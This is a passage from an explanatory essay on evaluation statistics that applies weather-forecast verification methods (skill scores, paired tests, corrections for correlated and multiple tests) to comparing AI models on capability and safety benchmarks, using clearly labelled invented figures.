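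| Baseline | Baseline's score | Skill of Model A | Skill of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Older model | 76% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Human experts | 90% | −0.90 | −1.00 |

Changing the baseline can't change the order of A and B, because both calculations divide by the same baseline error. It changes only the size of the scores and the gap between them. A developer could therefore accurately say either that Model A removed three quarters of the errors or that it makes nearly twice as many errors as an expert.

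Guessing is a useful minimum baseline, but any competent model will beat it easily. An earlier model is a more informative baseline for someone deciding whether to upgrade, if it is the model they would otherwise use. But a developer can make almost any release look good by choosing an old enough predecessor.

Human experts are the natural baseline when the decision is whether to give a model work that people now do. With the local forecasters in Oklahoma City as the baseline, the LFM system's skill, based on mean absolute error, was 1 − 3.35/2.80 = −0.20. This was a fair comparison because forecasting that city's weather was their ordinary job. Human baselines for AI are harder to set up because a specialist may do badly outside a narrow field, and people's scores depend on how much time they have, whether they can look things up and how hard they try. A report that gives only "human experts: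 90%" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the comparison.

The table below uses the older model as the baseline for all six invented metrics, converting successes into errors where necessary. The last column is for a model that refuses every request.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0.28 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Software repair tasks | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
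| Mathematics problems | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.50 |
| Long-document questions | 0.21 | 0.17 | −3.17 |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.20 | 0.00 | −19.00 |

For coding, the older model fails on 50% of tasks and Model A on 36%, so A's skill is 1 − 36/50 = 0.28. For harmful requests, the older model answers 2.0% and Model B 0.6%, so B's skill is 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.70. A leads by 4 percentage points in coding and B by only 0.6 points on harmful requests, but B's lead in skill is nearly four times as large as A's, 0.30 against 0.08. The larger lead in skill doesn't establish that B's advantage matters more, but it would have a large effect on an index that averaged the six scores.

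*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) raises three objections to skill scores. The first is that a perfect score is often impossible. Weather observations are never exact, so even a flawless model would appear to make errors. Similarly, if the answer key were wrong for 10 of the 200 mathematics problems, a model that solved every problem would score 95%. If only avoidable errors counted, Model B would have removed 43% of them instead of the 38% in the table.

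Wheatcroft's second objection is that the ratio is biased in small samples. For example, when two equally good systems have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill based on squared error is −2/(N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. That is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with a hundred, so the baseline tends to look better than it is. The bias is small on a benchmark with hundreds of items, but the ratio can still be unstable when failures are rare. The older model answered 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If it had happened to answer 15, A's skill would have been 0.20 instead of 0.40.

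The third objection is that skill scores can be harder to interpret than the original figures, and Wheatcroft would often report the plain difference instead. That works well for coding, where "four more tasks in every hundred" is clear. It works less well for rare failures, where a difference of 0.6 points sounds trivial even though it means B answers half as many harmful requests as A.

### AILuminate's grades

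MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbot safety against a reference system. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of language models checks whether each response violates the benchmark's rules.

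In *AILuminate* (2025), a system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the rules. MLCommons divides this by the reference system's percentage and converts the ratio into a grade. The ratio equals 1 minus the skill score, so each grade also corresponds to a range of skill scores.

| Grade | Violating responses | Equivalent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all responses | Depends on the reference |
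| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference rate | 0.5 or more |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | −2 to −0.5 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | −2 or less |

MLCommons builds the reference from the two safest "accessible" systems, which have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better, since one has a ratio of exactly 1 and the other's is no higher. The grade therefore compares a system with small, freely available models. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the state of the art, and warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe.

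Using a reference also offsets some measurement error. MLCommons tuned its automatic judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. They make the same mistake with the reference system's responses, and *AILuminate* argues that this substantially reduces the effect on grades. But the errors don't cancel completely. Suppose a system actually violates the rules in 1% of responses and the reference in 2%. The ratio is 0.5, and the grade is Very Good. If the judges also flag 1% of the acceptable responses from each, the measured rates become about 2% and 3%. The ratio rises to 0.67, and the grade falls to Good.

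### A model that refuses everything

A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt would produce no violating responses, so AILuminate's formula would grade it Excellent. It is like the forecaster who never predicts a tornado. MLCommons has a rule against tuning a system to refuse the topics in the benchmark, but the grade does not measure helpfulness. A model can also score well because it is incompetent. *AILuminate* reports that in a pilot test with images, some open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

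For this reason, a report should show the score for harmless requests beside the score for harmful ones. In the invented comparison, the model that refuses everything has a perfect skill of 1.00 on harmful requests. Its skill on harmless requests is −19.00, because it refuses 100% of them and the older model refuses 5%. Readers who saw both rows would not mistake it for a good model.

Some evaluators combine the two error rates into one. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and weights each error rate by the share of prompts it applies to. Refusing everything then gives an error rate of 250/450, or 56%, and fully answering everything gives 200/450, or 44%. Both strategies score badly, and refusing everything scores worse only because the benchmark has more harmless prompts.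 The formula treats refusing a harmless prompt and answering a harmful one as equally bad, which few people would accept for the most dangerous requests.

The opposite baseline, a model that never refuses, is just as necessary. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests how often models refuse biological research prompts and includes a control set of explicitly harmful prompts that they should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused at most 1.3% of the control set, while seven other models refused between 9% and 73%. If a model refuses almost nothing, its low refusal rate on legitimate research is no evidence that it can tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones.

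Hamill and Juras's advice to test the scoring method on a forecast with no skill also applies to AI evaluation. Before evaluating real models, an evaluator can run programs that always refuse, always comply or choose answers at random. If one of them does well, the scoring needs to change.

### When the baseline ages

Baselines can become outdated. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* says that forecasts are often judged against a 30-year average. As the climate warms, that average falls below current temperatures, and a forecaster can raise their skill score just by predicting warmer weather than normal. Barnston (2010) found that seasonal forecasts had more skill for temperature than for rainfall, partly because forecasters had correctly raised the chances of above-normal temperatures in line with the warming trend. Anticipating a trend is useful, but it is a separate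 ability from predicting how one summer will differ from the next.

AI models improve so quickly that a fixed baseline soon becomes too easy to beat. Suppose two future models answer 0.10% and 0.05% of harmful requests. Measured against the older model's 2.0%, their skill scores are 0.95 and 0.975, which look almost identical even though one model fails twice as often as the other. A newer baseline with a lower failure rate would widen the gap between their scores.

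Replacing the baseline changes the meaning of every score, though. *AILuminate* expects its reference system to improve over time, which would raise the standard. If we apply its cut-offs to the invented models, A earns Good because it answers 0.6 times as many harmful requests as the older model, which serves as the reference, and B earns Very Good because it answers 0.3 times as many. If a new reference answered only 0.3% of harmful requests, the ratios would rise to 4 and 2, and the grades would fall to Poor and Fair, even though neither model had changed. A buyer could reasonably want the stricter grades, since safer alternatives would now exist, but someone who compared the old and new grades might conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

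MLCommons deals with this by retiring old results. Developers must state the benchmark's version number and label results from withdrawn versions "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". This protects buyers from outdated grades but makes long-term progress harder to follow. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic and knowledge of Iraqi civic life, instead keeps every run as a dated record of one model version on one version of the question bank. Readers can see the full history, but scores from different versions of the question bank aren't directly comparable.

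When only the baseline changes and the test items stay the same, anyone can convert the old scores:

new skill = 1 − (1 − old skill) × (old baseline's error / new baseline's error)

Suppose the new baseline solves 60% of the coding tasks, so its error is 40% instead of 50%. Model A's skill falls from 0.28 to 1 − 0.72 × 50/40 = 0.10, and Model B's falls from 0.20 to 0. The conversion requires the raw scores of both baselines, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any skill score or grade. When the test items change as well, evaluators have to run the old baseline on the new items. If its developer has withdrawn the old baseline by then, evaluators cannot connect the old series of scores to the new one.

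## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Part of any model's lead over its baseline can be luck. In an experiment published in 2016, ECMWF measured how much by comparing two scientifically identical versions of its forecast model and counting how often one came out better in the usual significance test.

An unplanned repeat of some experiments had raised the suspicion that the test produced too many false positives. ECMWF had found a fault in its compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and had to rerun a set of experiments with 360 forecasts each. The first run showed a statistically significant effect on seven-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, but the rerun showed one in the southern hemisphere instead.

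### An upgrade that changed nothing

For the 2016 experiment, ECMWF changed only the number of processors that shared the calculations. This can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different total. Weather is chaotic, so these tiny differences grow until the two versions make visibly different forecasts. Neither version is better, so any gap between their average scores comes from chance. The experiment therefore shows how scores differ under the null hypothesis, which is that a change has no effect on average.

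ECMWF ran both versions twice a day from January 2011 to July 2013, which gave 1,885 pairs of forecasts. It also ran a version without data from one of seven similar satellite instruments that measure temperature. Losing that data made five-day forecasts about 0.5% worse, a typical size for the changes a weather centre has to judge.

The main score was the RMSE for 500 hPa geopotential height in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. At five days it ranged from about 20 m in summer to 65 m in winter. A comparison of one version's average with the other's would have to find a difference of a few centimetres or decimetres among those swings. ECMWF instead subtracts one version's error from the other's for each forecast date. Both versions face the same weather on that date, so the seasons and most of the easy and hard spells cancel out. The test then uses these paired differences:

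z = d̄ / (k × s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average paired difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (their typical spread) and n is the number of forecasts. The quantity s/√n is the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. The factor k is 1 if the forecasts are independent and otherwise corrects for their dependence. If a change has no effect and n is large, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so forecasters usually call a result beyond that range significant.

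Removing the satellite instrument increased the error by 0.18 m on average, and the differences in error had a standard deviation of 1.76 m. With about 1,875 five-day forecasts and k = 1, z is about 4.4. The effect is clearly real, although it is only a tenth of the typical variation from one forecast to the next.

Few centres can run tests for two and a half years, so ECMWF cut the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts, or about a month each. The loss of the instrument looked significant in only five blocks. The change in processors looked significant in three, when chance should have produced one or two. When ECMWF relaxed the confidence level from 95% to 80%, this meaningless change looked significant in 13 blocks. A set of 124 tests at the 95% level, which added the southern hemisphere and used other lead times, gave 14 false positives, when chance should have produced about six.

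### Forecasts that repeat each other

The test found significant differences too often because it treated successive forecasts as independent. If one version does better this morning, it is slightly more likely to do better this evening. The correlation between paired differences was 0.15 for forecasts 12 hours apart, 0.07 for those 24 hours apart and about zero beyond that. These correlations multiply the variance of the average by roughly 1 + 2 × (0.15 + 0.07) = 1.44, and the standard error by √1.44 = 1.20. ECMWF's fuller calculation gives k = 1.22.

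With this correction, the uncorrected z must exceed about 2.4 instead of 1.96, and the number of false positives in the 124 tests falls from 14 to six. We can also express the correction as an effective sample size of n/k², which means that 60 forecasts carry as much information as about 40 independent ones.

ECMWF estimates that a difference of 0.5% at day five reaches significance with 424 forecasts. With 40 forecasts, the difference would have to be about 2%, and a difference of 0.2% would need around 3,000 forecasts. Running one forecast a day instead of two would make the forecasts less correlated, so 327 would be enough for a difference of 0.5%, but the test would last 327 days instead of 212.

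Even with 424 forecasts, a test will miss a real 0.5% change about half the time, because the measured effect will fall below the 0.5% threshold. A tester would need roughly 870 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting it. These numbers also depend on the forecast model. In later ECMWF tests at higher resolution, the standard deviation was nearly twice as large, so detecting the same difference in metres would require almost four times as many forecasts.

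### The paired test for two AI models

AI evaluators can pair scores by test item instead of by date. Miller (2024) argued for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and complained that developers usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is significant. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and aims to estimate how the models would compare on the whole population.

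For items that a model either passes or fails, the calculation is short. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Items that both models pass, or both fail, don't affect the difference between them. Let b be the number of items on which only A succeeds and c the number on which only B does. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c items is like a coin toss, and b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). So:

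z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the invented comparison, both models solve the same 260 of the 500 coding tasks and fail the same 140. A alone solves another 60, and B alone solves the remaining 40, so z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0. The table gives invented counts for all six metrics.

| Metric | Model A only | Model B only | Better model | Paired z | Unpaired z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 60 | 40 | A | 2.0 | 1.3 |
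| Software repair tasks solved | 45 | 30 | A | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 15 | 25 | B | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Long-document questions answered correctly | 30 | 26 | A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 4 | B | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 25 | 35 | A | 1.3 | 1.1 |

A reader could calculate the last column from the published percentages alone. For coding, the unpaired standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500), or 3.1 percentage points, so the 4-point lead gives z = 1.3. The paired standard error is only 2 points. The unpaired one is larger because it allows for one model getting easier tasks, but here both models had the same tasks. Kübler and colleagues estimate that when two versions of a model each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be.

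Only the coding result exceeds 1.96, and only barely. A fair coin tossed 100 times splits 60–40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time, so under an exact calculation even this result does not meet the usual 5% threshold. The z value corresponds to 4.6% because it is based on a bell curve that only approximates the coin tosses. Kübler and colleagues use an exact test that counts only splits in one direction, which would halve the 5.7%. That suits their purpose of finding out whether a modified model has become worse, but it would not be fair here because we had no reason to expect A to win before seeing the results.

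Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the paired differences. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions. If A's true lead in coding is 4 points, the invented counts also require about 970 tasks, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. On a fresh set of 500, A's lead would be significant only about half the time.

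### Small tests and rare failures

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the bell curve approximation when there are many items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many of the benchmarks people now care about are too small for it. Expert-written questions are expensive, and specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of them. In simulated tests with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the test results, had the same problem.

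The approximation fails most obviously when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose a future model answered none of the 1,000 harmful requests. Its estimated standard error would be √(0 × 1/1,000) = 0, which implies that the true rate is exactly zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to 0.38%. At the upper end, a chatbot that received a million such requests would give 3,800 harmful answers. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about how good the model might be. In their simulations, only the Bayesian method worked well for comparing two models on the same few questions.

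Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual approximation is generally sufficient when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests. This seems right, and the row for harmful requests shows why a fixed minimum number of items would not work. Only 14 of that test's 1,000 prompts distinguish A from B. The approximation gives an 11% chance of a split at least as uneven as 10–4, while the exact figure is 18%. Model B's halved rate of harmful answers is not significant by either method.

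### Related test items

Test questions can repeat each other, just as successive forecasts do. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller accounts for this with the clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as the independent unit. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was only 10% larger, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from each benchmark's data.

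Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much the choice of items matters. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that contains many variants of each question. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one random selection to the next. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The standard formula for the loss of information is

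effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so 100 problems in groups of ten are worth about 13 independent ones.

The correlation is usually much weaker when the tasks in a group are less closely related. Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in one of 12 Python software projects. A weak correlation can still change a borderline result. Suppose the 500 invented coding tasks came from 50 projects, ten from each, and the paired differences within a project had a correlation of 0.05. The standard error would grow by √(1 + 9 × 0.05) = 1.20, almost the same factor as in ECMWF's experiment, and z would fall from 2.0 to 1.7. For a comparison between models, ρ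 has to be the correlation of the paired differences. The correlation of the scores themselves may be much larger, because it includes difficulty that affects both models equally.

Clustered methods become unreliable when there are very few groups. When Qiu resampled whole groups, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Two projects give little information about how much projects vary. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from earlier results instead. Data from ten systems previously tested on SWE-bench Verified predicted the typical variation for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Similarly, for weather forecasts, ECMWF prefers a fixed value of k based on its long experiment, because an estimate from 360 forecasts is so uncertain that the correction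 could easily range from 12% to 31%.

### Running the same model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task today and fail on it tomorrow. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run noise from item noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If each model answers every question K times, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

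(item variance + run variance of A / K + run variance of B / K) / n

Adding questions reduces every term, while adding runs reduces only the run noise. Suppose that rerunning either invented model changes its result on 40 of the 500 coding tasks. The difference between A and B has a standard deviation of about ten tasks, so its variance is about 100, of which run noise accounts for 40 and item noise for 60. With four runs of each model, the variance would fall to 60 + 40/4 = 70. If A's average lead stayed at 20 tasks, z would rise from 2.0 to 2.4, and further runs could not raise it above 2.6.

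Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, once the scores are paired, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the scores reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

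Run noise can make up a larger share of the variance when comparing two agents than when scoring one, because task difficulty largely cancels in a comparison. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for a Claude Sonnet agent that repeated 87 tasks. The variance between tasks was 0.143 and the variance between runs of the same task was 0.040, so run noise made up less than a quarter of the total. Suppose a second agent had the same variances, and the two agents' success rates on each task had a correlation of 0.9. For the difference between their scores, the variance between tasks would be 2 × 0.143 × 0.1 = 0.029, while the variance between runs would be 2 × 0.040 = 0.080.

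Run noise can be large for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs of one agent produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero did not remove the variation. Miller advises against doing this because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the item noise.

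Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those numbers account only for run noise. Thirty-six runs could establish that one agent is a point better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on 500 others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of each pairing on a single task, which measures run noise on that task very precisely but can't measure item noise.

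Other agents' scores vary much less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times and got exactly the same score on 48 of them every time. Its average success rate was 87%. With only 50 tasks, the standard error from item noise is nearly 5 points, and repeated runs on the same tasks don't reveal it.

Run noise also matters less when models are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, repeated its evaluation three times. Hy4-Preview came first each time and averaged 6 points more than the second-placed agent. But Grok 4.6 led GLM-5.3-Flash by 2 points in the first round and trailed it by 4 in the third.

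### A null experiment for AI

AI evaluators can copy ECMWF's experiment by comparing a model with itself. *AgentLens* (2026) ran an unchanged GLM-5.1 five times, and its scores on a 100-point quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.94 = 1.3 points, so a lead of less than about twice that, or 2.6 points, could easily come from variation between runs. The average score was fairly stable even though the model passed in some runs and failed in others on 16 of the 32 test scenarios.

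When an exact repeat gives an identical result, the evaluator needs a harmless change like ECMWF's change of processors. One such change happens by itself, because many open-weight models receive today's date in a hidden instruction before the user's message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six of these models on four benchmarks whose answers don't depend on the date, keeping everything else fixed. Moving the date by one day changed whether the answer was correct on a median of 4.3% of items. Changing the batch size, the number of requests processed together, did so on 4.2%.

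Most of these changes cancelled out. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of items changed, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, we would expect accuracy on the 96 test items to move by about 2.1 points, so the direction of the changes seems to have been close to random. This is encouraging for McNemar's test, which assumes that differences in either direction are equally likely when two models are equally good.

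Kübler and colleagues checked the test more directly. They applied it to methods that speed up a model and should change its answers only through rounding differences of the kind ECMWF used. The test did not flag these methods, but it did flag modifications that had made a model worse.

A null experiment has to leave the model's ability unchanged, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. Wang compared models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On one benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would explain. The test may have been correct, because an unlucky start to training can produce a worse model. Rerunning an unchanged model also doesn't measure item noise. Two different AI models disagree partly because each is better at some kinds of task, and a model compared with itself has no such disagreements. By contrast, when ECMWF removed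 the satellite instrument, the paired differences varied about as much as in the null experiment, so nearly all the variation came from chaos.

### Are test items a sample of anything?

Miller's population of questions is imaginary. Benchmark developers choose questions that are available, easy to mark and hard enough to be interesting. SWE-bench Verified, for example, covers only 12 projects in one programming language. A critic could reasonably ask what a standard error means when the questions aren't a random sample.

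One answer is to make a narrower claim, about only the items in the test. There is then no item noise, and the only uncertainty is whether the models would get the same results if run again. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance. But most people who read a coding score want to know how the models would do on other coding tasks, which the narrower claim doesn't cover.

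The standard error measures the least uncertainty a reader should have. If A's lead could easily disappear on another set of tasks chosen in the same way, we have little reason to expect it to survive on tasks chosen differently. A significant lead passes this check, but the benchmark may still be unlike the reader's own work, which no significance test can detect. When Qiu chose software projects with equal probability, instead of giving more weight to those with more tasks, average scores fell by 3 to 4 points. Adding more tasks while still favoring those projects would have reduced the standard error without correcting that difference.

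ECMWF's test period was not a random sample of future weather either. ECMWF is still in a stronger position, because next year's weather will come from the same atmosphere, while users may start giving an AI model work that no benchmark author thought of.

### Significant and important differences

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, as on ECMWF's scorecards. Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss of accuracy of only 0.3% because they combined several large benchmarks. Most users would accept that loss for a much cheaper model, but a developer who plans ten such changes might not. ECMWF can't overlook many losses of 0.5% either, because its forecasts improve by about 2% a year through dozens of small changes.

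An important difference can also fail to reach significance. Model B answered 0.6% of harmful requests and A answered 1.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 points in B's favour to 0.1 points in A's, so B could be much safer or no safer. The difference is not significant, but that doesn't show the models are equally safe. If they cost the same and someone had to choose today on this row alone, B would be the sensible choice, because the 5% threshold exists to limit false claims and a buyer has no reason to favour A until B passes it. A developer who wants to announce that B halves the rate of harmful answers needs more evidence. If the true rates are the ones in the table, a test with an 80% chance of confirming the difference would need about 3,000 prompts, three times as many as the invented benchmark has, and more to account for comparing six metrics.

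## How many separate findings does a long table of metrics contain?

The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of metrics tested, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons. If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level correctly finds no significant difference 95% of the time. Six independent tests will all be correct with probability 0.95⁶ = 0.735, so the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. With 20 independent tests, it is 64%.

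### A stricter threshold

The Šidák correction, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák, makes each test stricter so that the whole set has only a 5% chance of producing any false positives. Let α be the false positive rate of each test and N the number of independent tests. The chance that none of them gives a false positive is (1 − α)^N. Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for α gives

α = 1 − 0.95^(1/N)

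For six tests, α is 0.85%, and z has to exceed 2.63 instead of 1.96. Model A's lead in coding had the largest z of the six, at 2.0, so no difference between A and B is significant after the correction. The coding lead would not be significant even in a table with two metrics, where the threshold is 2.24.

A stricter threshold requires more data. If the true differences match the invented table, an evaluation needs about 1,500 coding tasks instead of 970 to have an 80% chance of confirming A's lead. It needs about 4,700 prompts instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of confirming B's lower rate of harmful answers.

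N depends on how many results the evaluator was prepared to treat as a finding. A developer who named coding as the only metric of interest before the test would need a z of just 1.96. One who looked at all six metrics and then announced the coding result has run six tests, even if the other five results go unpublished. ECMWF's 2016 study, which included the null experiment, makes the same distinction. Claiming that one change improves five-day height forecasts in the northern hemisphere involves one test, while claiming that one of three versions improves some forecast, somewhere, at some lead time involves about 12.

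A developer could also exploit the correction by adding metrics. Suppose a new model answers more harmful requests than its predecessor, with a z of 3. That passes the threshold for six metrics but not the one for 100, which is about 3.5, so adding 94 unrelated metrics would make the increase non-significant. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the most important safety metrics in advance and testing them as a separate group.

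### Weather maps and the false discovery rate

Climate researchers often run a separate test at every point on a map and mark the significant points with dots (stippling). *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses* describes a search for a 51-year trend in a climate index at 3,024 locations in the northern hemisphere. Even if nothing had changed anywhere, about 150 of them would appear significant at the 5% level. An older method showed that the index had changed somewhere on the map, but it couldn't identify the locations.

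The Šidák correction would identify individual locations, but with thousands of tests it misses most real changes. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares significant. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m tests. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.
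2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × q, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate, and declare the k smallest p-values significant.

An invented map shows how the methods differ. It has 1,000 independent locations, of which 100 have really changed. An uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting each of those changes. The table gives the approximate average results.

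| Method | Real changes found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 80 | 45 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 39 | 2 |
| Šidák correction | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, argues that meteorologists and climatologists routinely overstate their results because most of them test each gridpoint separately without correcting for the number of tests. Neighbouring points on a map tend to have similar errors, so false positives often form patches that look like real physical features. A researcher may then invent an explanation for a chance pattern. Wilks recommends controlling the false discovery rate, partly because the procedure is only modestly sensitive to correlations between neighbouring points.

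Readers of AI metrics can easily make the same mistake. If a model improves on four metrics that all use the same coding tasks, a reader may look for a change in training to explain it, even though one lucky selection of tasks could have produced all four gains.

None of the differences between A and B is significant when we control the false discovery rate, either. The smallest p-value is 4.6%, for coding. To control the rate at 5%, the smallest of six p-values has to be below 0.83% unless several others are also low. The method suits searching many benchmarks for differences worth investigating, where a few false leads do little harm. For a headline claim about one metric, the Šidák correction is safer.

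### Four independent scores in two hemispheres

Many cells on a weather scorecard repeat each other, so counting them all as independent tests would make the correction for multiple testing too strict. ECMWF estimated the number of independent tests from its null experiment by measuring how closely the paired differences in one score correlated with those in another.

The version that made the better five-day forecast usually made the better six-day forecast too. The correlation with day five fell to 0.1 or less by days one and ten. Errors in wind and the anomaly correlation for height added little information beyond the RMSE for height, although relative humidity was more distinct, with a correlation of about 0.5. Results for the two hemispheres were uncorrelated. ECMWF concluded that each hemisphere had about two independent scores, one for days three to six and one for days seven to ten,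 which makes four in total.

That estimate leaves out the tropics, the stratosphere and the first few days of the forecast, so a full scorecard contains more than four. It also assumes that uncorrelated scores are independent, which isn't always true. But even with four tests per experiment, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% for one experiment and 34% for two. Researchers who try three versions of a change make 12 tests, which raises the chance to 46%. To bring it back to 5%, they need a z of 2.87.

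Correcting for four tests raises the number of forecasts needed to confirm a 0.5% improvement at day five from 424 to 674. ECMWF therefore recommends first choosing the best candidate from other evidence, then running one long experiment on it.

A row of blue cells can also be misleading. In the null experiment, one version sometimes looked better for three or four forecast days in a row because a single chance result appeared in several cells.

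### GraphCast's 1,380 targets

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) compared a Google DeepMind weather model trained on past data with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, the most accurate single forecast then in operation. In a much larger count that became well known, the model had a lower RMSE on 90.3% of 1,380 targets and a significantly lower one on 89.9%.

A target is one variable at one height and one lead time. The comparison included five variables (temperature, humidity, geopotential height, and the eastward and northward components of the wind) at each of 13 pressure levels, plus four variables near the ground. That makes 69 combinations of variable and height. Each was scored at 20 lead times, every 12 hours up to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets.

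Scores on neighbouring targets are correlated because weather systems are several kilometres deep and last for days. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place will be wrong at several pressure levels and probably still wrong 12 hours later. If the researchers had scored the forecasts every six hours, they would have had 2,760 targets and hardly any more information. They left the northward wind at 10 metres out of a separate comparison with another learned model because it is highly correlated with the eastward wind, but both components count towards the 1,380 targets.

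The significance tests followed ECMWF's method, including its correction for similarity between successive forecasts. Each target had 729 or 730 forecasts from 2018, equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones. The smallest effective samples were mostly for targets high in the atmosphere and at short lead times. The correction doesn't account for similarities between targets, and Lam and colleagues describe no correction for making 1,380 tests.

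In this case the omission hardly matters. Even if all 1,380 tests were independent, the Šidák threshold would be a z of about 4.1. Lam and colleagues publish detailed results for 117 targets. GraphCast is significantly better on 94 of them, and only four of those 94 would miss that threshold. Many of the others have test statistics above 20, so chance can't explain GraphCast's advantage.

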